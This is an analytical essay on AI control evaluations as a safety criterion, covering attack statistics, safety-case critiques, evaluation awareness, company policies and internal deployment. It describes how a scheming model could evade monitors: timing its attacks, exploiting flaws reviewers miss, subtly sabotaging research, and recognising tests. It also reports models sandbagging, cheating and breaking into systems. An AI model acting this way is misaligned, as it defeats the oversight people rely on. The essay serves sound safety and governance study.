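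These calculations suit harms that happen in a single recognisable act, such as the theft of card numbers. An agent that made the billing code slightly worse every week might never do anything that proved its intent, so there might be no first detection to act on.

### When attempts are not independent

The 64% figure assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 2% chance that a faulty update has disabled the monitor, and that attacks on the billing system all succeed if it has and all fail otherwise. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls from 64% to 2%. When a single success is enough to cause the harm, a shared cause of this kind makes the independent calculation overstate the risk.

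For a harm that takes several successes, assuming that attempts are independent makes the calculation too optimistic. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give the example of a task with two steps and a hidden condition that decides every attempt. If the theft required the agent to get past the measures twice, with an independent 2% chance each time, the combined chance would be 0.04%. If the hidden condition decides both attempts, the chance is still 2%, fifty times as high. A limit on the average success rate therefore cannot support a claim about a task with several steps. The limit has to hold for each attempt, whatever happened in earlier ones.

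The claim that test results can support also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a harmful task with four steps, where testers have run ten trials of each step and seen no successes. The testers want to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. They can claim this for a deployment with up to 169 attempts at individual steps if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress. This helps explain why Redwood Research lists regular resets and limits on communication between AIs among the things that make control easier.

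An attacker that can choose its moment is a bigger problem for the billing company than either kind of dependence. In the earlier case where all ten successes came during database upgrades, a schemer that waits for an upgrade has a 20% chance of succeeding before its first detection, provided the measures stopped every other attack during upgrades. The shutdown rule then gives much less protection than the 2% average suggested. The testers would notice this pattern only after looking at the results, so they should run new trials on upgrades to check that it isn't a coincidence.

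Korbak expects that developers of more capable models will have to stop treating trials as independent and instead simulate a deployment in which the model attacks at whatever rate gives it the best chance of success. Attacking often can make the model more likely to be caught. In an example from Redwood Research, a model makes 1,000 attempts during its deployment, and the company watches the first 0.25% of its work very carefully. If the model cannot tell how far along the deployment is, there is a 92% chance that at least one attempt falls in that early period, though the people watching could still miss it.

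### The chance that the model is hostile

The calculations so far assume the model is a schemer, so the overall risk also depends on the chance that it is one. Redwood Research works through an example with invented numbers. Before training, a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that its model will scheme. In the control evaluation, the stand-in attacker escapes 0.5% of the time. The developer is unsure how well the test represents reality, so it puts the real chance of an escape before the first detection at about 5%, and the chance of an escape at any time at 10%. The overall risk is 10% × 25%, or 2.5%.

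The largest change in this example comes from the developer's judgement about the test. Doubts about it raise the estimate from 0.5% to 5%, far more than a statistical bound on a decent sample would. This could happen if the developer is 90% confident in the 0.5% figure but sees a 10% chance that the test is badly wrong, in which case a real schemer would escape 45% of the time. The combined estimate is then about 5%, and running more trials of the same kind would hardly change it.

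In the next part of the example, the developer catches the model trying to escape, which raises the chance that it is a schemer from 25% to 100%. But the developer also finds that several measures would each have stopped the attempt, and it uses what it learns to improve them. It now puts the chance of an escape at 2%, so the overall risk falls slightly, from 2.5% to 2%. Redwood Research calls this an optimistic story and says that a close call could instead convince the developer to shut the model down.

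A cautious control case sets the probability of scheming to 1, because a competent schemer could fake the good behaviour that would justify a lower number. Experts also disagree widely about the probability, so a company could pick an estimate that gives the answer it wants. Setting it to 1 gives an upper bound on risk whatever the model's motives are, and leaves critics with one less thing to dispute.

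This caution requires stronger safety measures. To meet a 1% limit on overall risk, a company that assumes its model is a schemer has to get the chance of harm from a schemer down to 1%. A company that can convincingly argue that the chance of scheming is 10% could accept measures that a schemer would defeat one time in ten.

In practice, developers do not always take the cautious route of assuming that a model is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If the company assumed the misalignment was present, this part of its argument would rest on the second claim alone. The report therefore depends heavily on evidence that the models are not misaligned in this way, which a pure control case is meant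 to do without.

Outside reviewers have relied on similar evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reassuring about ordinary faults and schemers that act early, but it is little evidence against a schemer that is waiting for a better opportunity.

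### Criticism from safety engineers

Companies in the nuclear, aviation and other dangerous industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies did. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on that experience to argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. Their survey includes the sketch of a control safety case by Korbak and his co-authors.

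Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until the system is taken out of service. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument for safety is that tests found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers can trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of that process. A case that starts at the end may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

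Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers choose hazards. One influential framework counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether the same fault in a model's goals would be a hazard only above that threshold, and who would decide. In another published case, they found a claim about cyberattacks that cited evidence without explaining why the evidence supported it. A company would make the same mistake if it cited "2% of attacks succeeded" as support for "the deployment is safe" and left out the premises connecting the two.

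Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start with a risk assessment. The developer would identify the hazards, remove the ones it can, reduce the others and record the remaining risk, which a named person or body would take responsibility for accepting. A hazard log would track this work for as long as the system was in use. The safety case would then present the argument in a standard diagram that connects each claim to its support, with evidence from training, deployment and the period afterwards.

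They also recommend a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company that has reduced the risk to 0.9% could stop there under a fixed 1% limit, but under this principle it would have to keep making improvements until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The complaint about testing a finished product has less force for a control case, because the evaluation tests how the measures perform under attack and does not depend on the model having behaved well. But the sketch takes both the model and the list of harms as given. A hazard log and a record of every later change would strengthen the premises about harms and test conditions, which the statistics can't do. The engineering approach is less help in showing whether the stand-in can match the real model. Engineers can explain why a wing of a certain design will hold, but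 developers cannot yet trace a model's aims or its full abilities back to decisions made in training. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this complex and uncertain.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which helped write the control sketch, makes a different criticism in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that people who set out to write a safety case will look for reasons to think the model is safe. He expects this bias to be worse at a company that would carry on even if it could not make a good case. He would rather companies published a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, with comments from independent experts who have seen the unredacted version.

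Greenblatt himself raises the objection that a risk report gives up too much. Evidence will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for it. If critics have to prove danger, instead of developers having to prove safety, that lack of evidence counts for deployment rather than against it. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a badly argued safety case would lead anyone to stop them. He suggests including the safety case in the risk report, where outsiders can criticise it.

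## Why advocates call control a simpler criterion, and where the simplicity ends

Advocates call control simpler than the alternatives, even though a control safety case rests on four premises that each need their own evidence. They think a regulator could more easily judge whether a company's safety measures would stop a hostile model than whether the model is hostile. Redwood Research also expects people to agree more easily on standards of evidence for control than for other approaches.

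### The argument from testable ability

The argument starts from what Redwood Research considers the basic problem with evaluating alignment, which is that any good behaviour testers observe might be an act.

As an invented example, suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is a schemer. An honest agent would always pass the company's tests, but the company doesn't know how often a schemer would. If a schemer would fail each test half the time, one pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 5%, and passes on ten independent tests lower it to about 0.01%. If a schemer would always pass, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the company runs.

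In a control evaluation, the testers tell the model to attack. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, even if it can fake good intentions. If the stand-in attacker gets the planted card numbers out, the safety measures have failed, whatever the model's real intentions. Redwood Research therefore treats a control evaluation as a capability evaluation that tests the ability to defeat a given set of safety measures and cause serious harm. It thinks this is about as feasible as evaluating a company's security against human attackers. That takes skilled people and a lot of work, but the evaluators would know what they were trying to measure.

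Redwood Research keeps the test this simple by restricting the evidence a company may use. A company may argue that the model is unable to do something, but not that the company's training method tends to produce honest models or that the company can recognise deceit from activity inside the network, because both of those arguments depend on assumptions about what a scheming model would be like.

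The test also makes several assumptions in the attacker's favor. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, by Buck Shlegeris, lists the ones his team usually makes: the AIs are always trying to defeat the measures, know exactly what the measures are, can coordinate across all their copies, and can attack at whatever rate suits them best. Each would be difficult to test. Assuming them all leaves the testers with one main thing to measure, which is how well the model carries out an attack.

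Shlegeris thinks this would make a rule harder to game. If a company could argue that its model was bad at coordinating with its copies, a regulator would have to assess confusing experiments. The company might mislead the regulator on purpose, or run several weak experiments and report the ones that happened to look reassuring. But because of this caution, the test undervalues cheap measures that work only when one of the assumptions is false. Shlegeris thinks some of these measures are well worth using and would use judgement to give them extra credit, which makes the rule less simple.

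### Why early powerful models might need no breakthrough

In 2024, Redwood Research argued that companies could control the first very useful models without a fundamental research breakthrough, but had no method for confidently testing whether a capable model was scheming. Redwood called a model "very useful" if it could substantially reduce the danger from later AIs, probably by speeding up safety research and similar work by a large factor, perhaps 30.

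The claim depends on which abilities models gain first. A model that could speed up research this much would be able to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation. Those abilities would make it very dangerous without safety measures, but Redwood Research doubts they would make it uncontrollable. Safety research does not require skill at hacking or persuasion far beyond any human's. If a model were that far ahead of people at everything, an earlier, weaker model would probably already have been useful enough.

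Without such skills, a schemer could not easily distinguish a real opportunity from a staged one, and it might get no second attempt after being caught. Meanwhile, the company could keep testing its measures and fixing the holes. Redwood Research compares this to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects large holdings from many motivated hackers by constantly looking for its own weaknesses, though it thinks a developer's situation is probably harder than Coinbase's. It also admits that this part of its case is hard to justify briefly, because its optimism comes mostly from thinking through many possible attacks.

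A company might also gain little by moving to a much stronger model. In an example from Redwood Research, safety measures take three months to set up, and making all earlier work obsolete would take 30 years of unaided research. With a model that speeds up research 30 times, the whole project takes a year and three months. With a model that speeds it up 3,000 times, the research takes less than four days, but the setup still takes three months. A model a hundred times as fast therefore saves only about a year, and it may be far more dangerous.

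But the company needs to have that year. Redwood Research warned that a developer building stronger AI as fast as possible might have an uncontrollable model less than a year after its first very useful one. It hoped that the leading developers would be one to three years ahead of everyone else and could use the time. The argument that control needs no breakthrough therefore assumes that companies will show some restraint in what they build next.

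### What an alignment criterion would have to establish

Advocates of control compare it with a rule that would require a company to show that its model is not scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer might argue that scheming was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Two years later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that developers must be able to make confidently if they are to continue developing frontier AI safely. The claims concern "subversion", which means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

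1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

To support the claim about training, a developer has to examine the incentives in an enormous number of training tasks, any of which might have rewarded the wrong thing. The concern is realistic. Apollo Research's collection of findings, *A Science of Scheming*, includes a July 2026 paper on whether models are becoming better aligned or just better at doing what they believe the grader rewards. The paper found that the training that companies use in practice makes models seek reward more.

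The claim about internal deployment covers everything the model has done inside the company, so a single missed attempt would make it false. It also depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record means little if the developer would not have noticed an attempt. A control case may also need evidence about detection if the developer relies on reading the model's reasoning, but it doesn't need to show that training had no bad incentives or that the model has no bad tendencies.

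Outsiders have begun to examine these claims. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months working within OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, training data, and monitoring records. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

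A control criterion would still require this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Its examples are whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An outsider can't check either by testing a finished model, so if a control criterion is simpler, it is because the evidence is easier to interpret once someone has it.

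### What alignment measurements miss

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three sources of evidence and says that each falls short in some way. The company runs fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditors look for misbehaviour.

Fixed tests mainly detect problems that somebody has already thought of. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

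Models can also recognise many fixed tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect rather than behave as it normally would. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by testing models on material from real conversations, which makes them much less aware of being tested. But OpenAI says this method represents only risks that occur above a certain frequency, and a schemer waiting for one good opportunity would probably misbehave less often than that.

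Monitoring real work has the same weakness, since it can record an attack only after the model has tried one. Auditors can deliberately look for rare behaviour, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place.

Test recognition has already made some impressive results nearly useless as evidence. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over three days in 2026 and found that it falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

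Anthropic has a similar problem. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices. cheema (2026) compares the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The estimates were 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't adjust the company's other results for it.

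*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. In a setting that tempted it to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, in one setting, and calls it very tentative.

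Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves a bit worse in real use than in tests.

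The best evidence for alignment tests comes from Google DeepMind. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks, with opportunities to misbehave, in Google's own alignment research code. The models seldom recognised that they were in a test. They did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when a prompt gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act as independent agents.

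So evaluators can sometimes make a test realistic enough, at least for some models, but that may not last. By October, Apollo Research had reported a significant rise in how often Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon mentioned being in a test, though Apollo used its own tests. The model once greeted the evaluators it thought were reading its reasoning. Even a perfectly realistic test might not catch a scheming model that decided the opportunity wasn't good enough.

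Control evaluations largely avoid these problems, since the stand-in attacker acts on open instructions to attack.

### What a capability threshold leaves open

A capability threshold is the easiest of these criteria to state. For example, a rule might bar companies from deploying any model that scores above 60% on a certain test of hacking skill. If the model really is too weak to do serious harm, neither its motives nor the quality of the company's monitoring matters.

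Korbak said in 2025 that AI companies were already relying on arguments of this kind, usually without spelling them out. A company would run capability evaluations and conclude, for example, that its model could not meaningfully help someone develop a biological weapon. He expected such arguments to stop working soon, because models would become capable of causing harm and companies would have to rely on safeguards instead.

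A threshold does not measure whether those safeguards work. With a 60% limit, a firm with careful reviewers could not deploy a billing agent that scored 70%, while a careless firm could deploy one that scored 50%, even if the firm's systems were so weak that such an agent could do serious harm. Redwood Research agrees that capability evaluations are the easiest way to establish that models are safe while the models are still weak, but objects that these evaluations do not settle what a company should do once its models start to look dangerous.

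A supporter of thresholds could answer that the company should stop. Shlegeris describes a strict version of this view, under which nobody should build or deploy a model that is very capable and might plausibly be dangerously misaligned. He accepts that this is more cautious than control, but he prefers control because he thinks it is much more achievable in the political situation he expects. This judgement about governments and companies doesn't make the threshold a worse test of safety. He also notes that people who hold the strict view rarely make clear what "very capable" means.

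Capability is also becoming harder to measure. A 2026 report by METR found this for abilities relevant to AI research, which it also found were improving rapidly. Apollo Research found that Gemini 4 Argon scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and outscored the humans in the comparison. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show how much further its ability goes. Apollo said the result lowered its confidence in how well anyone could put limits on the model's capabilities.

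A test score can also be a poor guide to the danger it is supposed to indicate. In 2025, Apollo Research reported that its tests of simple abilities that scheming seems to require had limited power to predict how models would do in its tests of scheming itself. A company that infers from low scores on such ability tests that its model can't scheme could therefore be wrong.

Evaluators can combine several kinds of evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered means, motive and opportunity together to assess whether AI agents inside several companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. An assessment like this uses more of the evidence than a single criterion would. But someone has to weigh the three kinds of evidence against one another, so it would be harder to turn into a rule with a clear pass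 or fail.

### Complications inside the test

Two people who worked on the control safety case have become less confident that it is simple. One found control evaluations far more complicated than expected. The other, Shlegeris, says that control has less of a "simplicity advantage" than he used to think.

Shlegeris mentions the complication of deciding which models to trust. A company usually wants a weaker AI to help monitor the strong one, and it must be confident that the weaker AI is not itself a schemer. Redwood Research would decide this with capability evaluations, reasoning that a sufficiently weak model can't plausibly scheme. A control criterion therefore includes a capability threshold for the monitor. Shlegeris calls such judgements very messy and suspects that the idea of a "trusted" model may not be sound enough to rely on when control becomes important.

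Another complication is that the model may not show its full ability. Apollo Research found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately underperforming. Training the stand-in to succeed at the attack helps, but Shlegeris points out that it can also lead evaluators to overestimate the model's ability, because the training may teach it a skill it didn't have.

Testers can reduce this danger by training the model on some tasks and testing it on others, provided they have a large and varied supply. They may not have one for planning how to defeat a company's measures. Shlegeris suspects that success might depend on only a few insights. Once testers had taught the model those insights, they could no longer test whether it could have worked them out alone. This is one reason he would rather assume that the attacker plans well than try to measure how well it plans.

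Underestimating the attacker is the more dangerous error, because the company may then deploy a model that its measures can't stop. In 2024, Redwood Research roughly estimated that if a control evaluation indicated a chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the actual chance would probably be between 5% and 20%, because the evaluation itself might have failed.

That large correction weakens the case for treating a pass as sufficient by itself, but control evaluations still have their advantage over alignment tests. Testers who worry that the attacker held back can train it harder, bring in a new red team or plant a known flaw to see whether anyone finds it. They have fewer options if they worry that a well-behaved model is pretending, because they would see more good behaviour either way.

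Shlegeris has also become less hopeful because he had expected much of the benefit of a clean test to come when regulators demanded one, and he now thinks strong regulation is less likely. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years of his writing, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that no leading company will follow a plan that clear evidence shows would keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year. He thinks it would be reasonable to force companies to use his cautious assumptions if the political will existed.

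### Sabotaged research

A control evaluation needs a harm that testers can recognise, and stolen card numbers are an easy case. A harder one would be an agent that does safety research inside an AI company and persuades the company to trust a method that doesn't work. The agent could choose an unfair comparison, leave out an awkward result or put little effort into the one experiment that mattered.

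Honest researchers also make these mistakes, so a reviewer who finds one may correct it without suspecting an attack. The company then loses much of the protection it gets from shutting an agent down after the first detection. Redwood Research lists the manipulation of scientific results and conceptual arguments, along with hacking and persuasion, among the few areas where an AI far more skilled than humans would be hardest to control.

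In a trial, the red team knows which pieces of research contain sabotage, so it can count how many the reviewers miss. Estimating how much harm each missed one would have done is much harder. A false data label is easy to count, but a slightly misleading literature review might have no effect, or it might lead a company to abandon the right line of work for a year. The testers would have to estimate the harm without waiting to see what happened.

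One reply is to use research questions whose answers the testers already know and check whether the sabotaged project reaches a wrong answer. This works for some experiments, but companies want AI to do research mainly on questions that nobody has answered, and sabotage may be easiest to hide there. Another reply, which Redwood Research mentions in its general discussion of oversight, is to avoid using the most powerful models for work that people can't check well. A company that did this would lose some of the safety research that was supposed to justify building those models.

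Alignment evidence has an advantage here, because a model with no inclination to sabotage research won't do so in ways nobody thought to list. Evaluators can test for this inclination directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could distinguish the tests from real deployment, since a model that can might hide its inclination.

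### Why control has an upper limit

Safety measures and control evaluations both depend on the people and weaker AIs that a company trusts. Redwood Research expects the measures and the evaluations to fail as models get further ahead of these people and AIs, unless the company accepts measures so restrictive that the model is hardly worth using.

Control fails when people can no longer check the model's work in an area where mistakes or attacks are dangerous. Superhuman skill alone does not cause this, since a model could play Go far better than any human without being any harder to control. Suppose the billing agent submits a code change that looks harmless but exploits a flaw in the operating system that no human expert would find even after months of study. The reviewers approve it, and the monitor does not flag it because it is much weaker than the agent, which is the reason the company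 trusts it.

The red team and its stand-in might miss the same flaw. If the red team is overmatched and a control evaluation finds no successful attacks, the result would look the same whether the measures are strong or the testers can no longer find the attacks that would work. An alignment test has a similar problem at much lower levels of model ability, since a scheming model needs only enough skill to behave well during the test.

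Nobody knows exactly where this limit lies. When Redwood Research made its case in 2024, it treated GPT-4 as the model companies could trust to monitor stronger ones, and said it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developers. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between GPT-4 and the models it monitored would now be far wider. Companies that used a stronger monitor would need new grounds for trusting it. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and according to AIAIAI.FYI, it warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models.

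Shlegeris thinks the earliest dangerous schemers may be less competent than his cautious assumptions imply, so passing a control evaluation would take more protection than they require. Later schemers may match the assumptions, and the test would be about as cautious as it should be. He expects the schemers after that to be far too powerful for the test. Redwood Research thinks companies will eventually need methods that keep working as models improve, most obviously ways to ensure that models do not scheme at all.

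A rule based on control would therefore have to state when a pass stops counting. It might require that the red team still finds most of the weaknesses an independent group has hidden in the control measures, or it might limit how much less capable the monitor can be than the model it watches. Either condition would work partly as a capability limit, because a company could not use a model that was too capable for the testers to assess, however good its results looked. Redwood Research hopes that the point where control fails will be a somewhat clearer line than some other standards offer. To find that point, testers would have to notice that they were missing some attacks while they could still catch others.

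## Control evaluations in company policies and proposed laws

A rule that requires a passing control evaluation before powerful models can be used must specify which models and uses it covers, which harms the safety measures must prevent, and what counts as a pass. It must also specify who runs the test, when a pass stops being valid, when the developer must repeat the test, and what happens after a failure.

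### A draft criterion

This invented rule for companies that develop frontier models makes one choice on each point:

1. The rule covers any model that could cause a listed harm if it had no safety measures around it. It applies to every use of the model, including training, testing and research inside the company.
2. The listed harms are copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, running AI agents without the company's knowledge, and secretly tampering with the training of another model.
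3. The developer must show that a stand-in attacker that knows the safety measures would have at most a 1% chance of causing any listed harm over six months of use.
4. A red team that the developer pays for but does not choose runs the test. The result counts only if the team also finds nine in ten of the weaknesses that a separate group has hidden in the measures.
5. The developer repeats the test every six months, and also before it adopts a stronger model, gives a model new access or relaxes a measure.
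6. A developer that fails must stop the use in question within a day and tell the regulator. It may resume after passing a fresh test with new attacks.

A capability evaluation determines which models need a control evaluation. This spares developers from testing harmless models, but a company that underestimates a model's capabilities would skip the test when it was most needed. A regulator could instead require control evaluations for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Compliance would be easier to check, but the rule would cover some weak models and miss strong ones that took less computing power to train.

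Covering training is difficult because the finished model does not exist yet. The developer would have to use an earlier version as the stand-in attacker and allow for what the model might learn in the rest of the run.

The list of harms omits misleading safety research because testers can't easily measure how much damage a misleading result would do. A regulator that wanted to include it would have to accept a vaguer pass mark.

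The 1% limit applies to only one company for six months. If ten companies each ran a schemer at exactly that limit for five years, the chance of at least one listed harm would be about 63%, assuming the risks were independent. A regulator would do better to decide how much total risk it will accept, then set each company's limit accordingly.

The choice of tester matters more when the company has more to lose from a failed test. An internal red team would know the systems better than an outside one, but it would work for a company that could lose the use of its best model within a day. A milder rule might let the company keep using the model with less access while it fixed its control measures. This would give the company less reason to want a weak test, but the public would have less protection in the meantime.

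### What the companies have committed to

AI companies' published safety policies mostly concern what a model can do. METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability that require the company to strengthen its protections, and eight include conditions for halting development. None of the nine elements that METR found in many of the policies is a test of the safety measures against a hostile model.

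In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, looked for public control plans at eight companies. It found an early sketch at Google DeepMind and no public plan at the other seven. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind had called for control evaluations by name and for a safety case showing that deployment would be safe enough "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control".

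By the end of 2025, version 3.0 had replaced that text with a proposal to start with an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind wrote that models able to reason in ways nobody can monitor might need further measures, which it described as a subject of active research. The newer commitment is weaker on this point, because a company can install a monitor without finding out whether a capable attacker would get past it.

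OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The company's examples were an AI monitor, human approval of actions, reasoning that people can review, and logs that nobody can edit. Anthropic promised that once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, the company would identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain in writing how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. A control evaluation could support that explanation, but so could alignment tests or a description of the company's monitoring.

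All three companies have published more since then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on AI control, which covers monitoring and prevention, and a separate assessment of the risk of losing control. Google also described AI agents as potential insider threats in a roadmap for other businesses (Rowe, 2026, *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*). Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a review before internal deployment and includes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, though testing a monitor is only one part of a control evaluation.

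OpenAI's policy has changed fastest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

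Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It treated full safety cases as a goal to work towards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach to internal deployment as alignment tests combined with close monitoring.

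Only one of these commitments, in Google DeepMind's superseded version 2.0, clearly calls for a test against a hostile model. The rest describe monitoring and other safeguards, or a general argument that the risk is acceptable.

### Why internal deployment is the hard case

A regulator that tests only the finished product tests it after much of the risk from internal deployment has passed. Apollo Research gives the examples of a misaligned model starting a rogue deployment inside the company or trying to poison its successor. It also argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation.

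Anthropic also judged that misalignment it knew about, or that appeared only in certain contexts, was less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use of its models than through internal use.

Internal use is also hard to describe well enough to test. The billing agent does one job with fixed access, but an agent inside an AI company may help write the training code, run experiments and maintain the computers that its own monitor runs on. Researchers often change the agent's tasks and access, and each change could make the last control evaluation out of date.

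Some safeguards may not be running at all. In October, *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but did not name a specific one.

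The companies' accounts partly support him. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Both incidents happened during evaluations, in which testers often remove safeguards to see everything a model can do, so they are weaker evidence of how the companies run agents in everyday research. But a control rule that exempted testing would not have applied to either incident, which is why the draft criterion covers testing too.

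Chan also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model. A control evaluation could mislead in the same way if a company ran the test with every measure on and its staff later worked with some off. The draft rule would treat that as relaxing a measure and require a new test, but probably only someone inside the company would notice.

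### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually had too little access to run a control evaluation. METR (2026) described how it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the model and its raw reasoning. It also updated its own answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. The access OpenAI gave let METR test the model but not attack the safety measures around OpenAI's own agents.

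In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". More than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make the arrangement credible. They wanted evaluators to control what they write and to be paid regardless of their findings. They also wanted companies to bring in several organisations, let them publish with only limited redactions, and not retaliate over unflattering results. Evaluators, they said, should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

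The first arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to a handful of models, training and evaluation transcripts, and safety case documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

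OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. A more serious restriction for a control criterion is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

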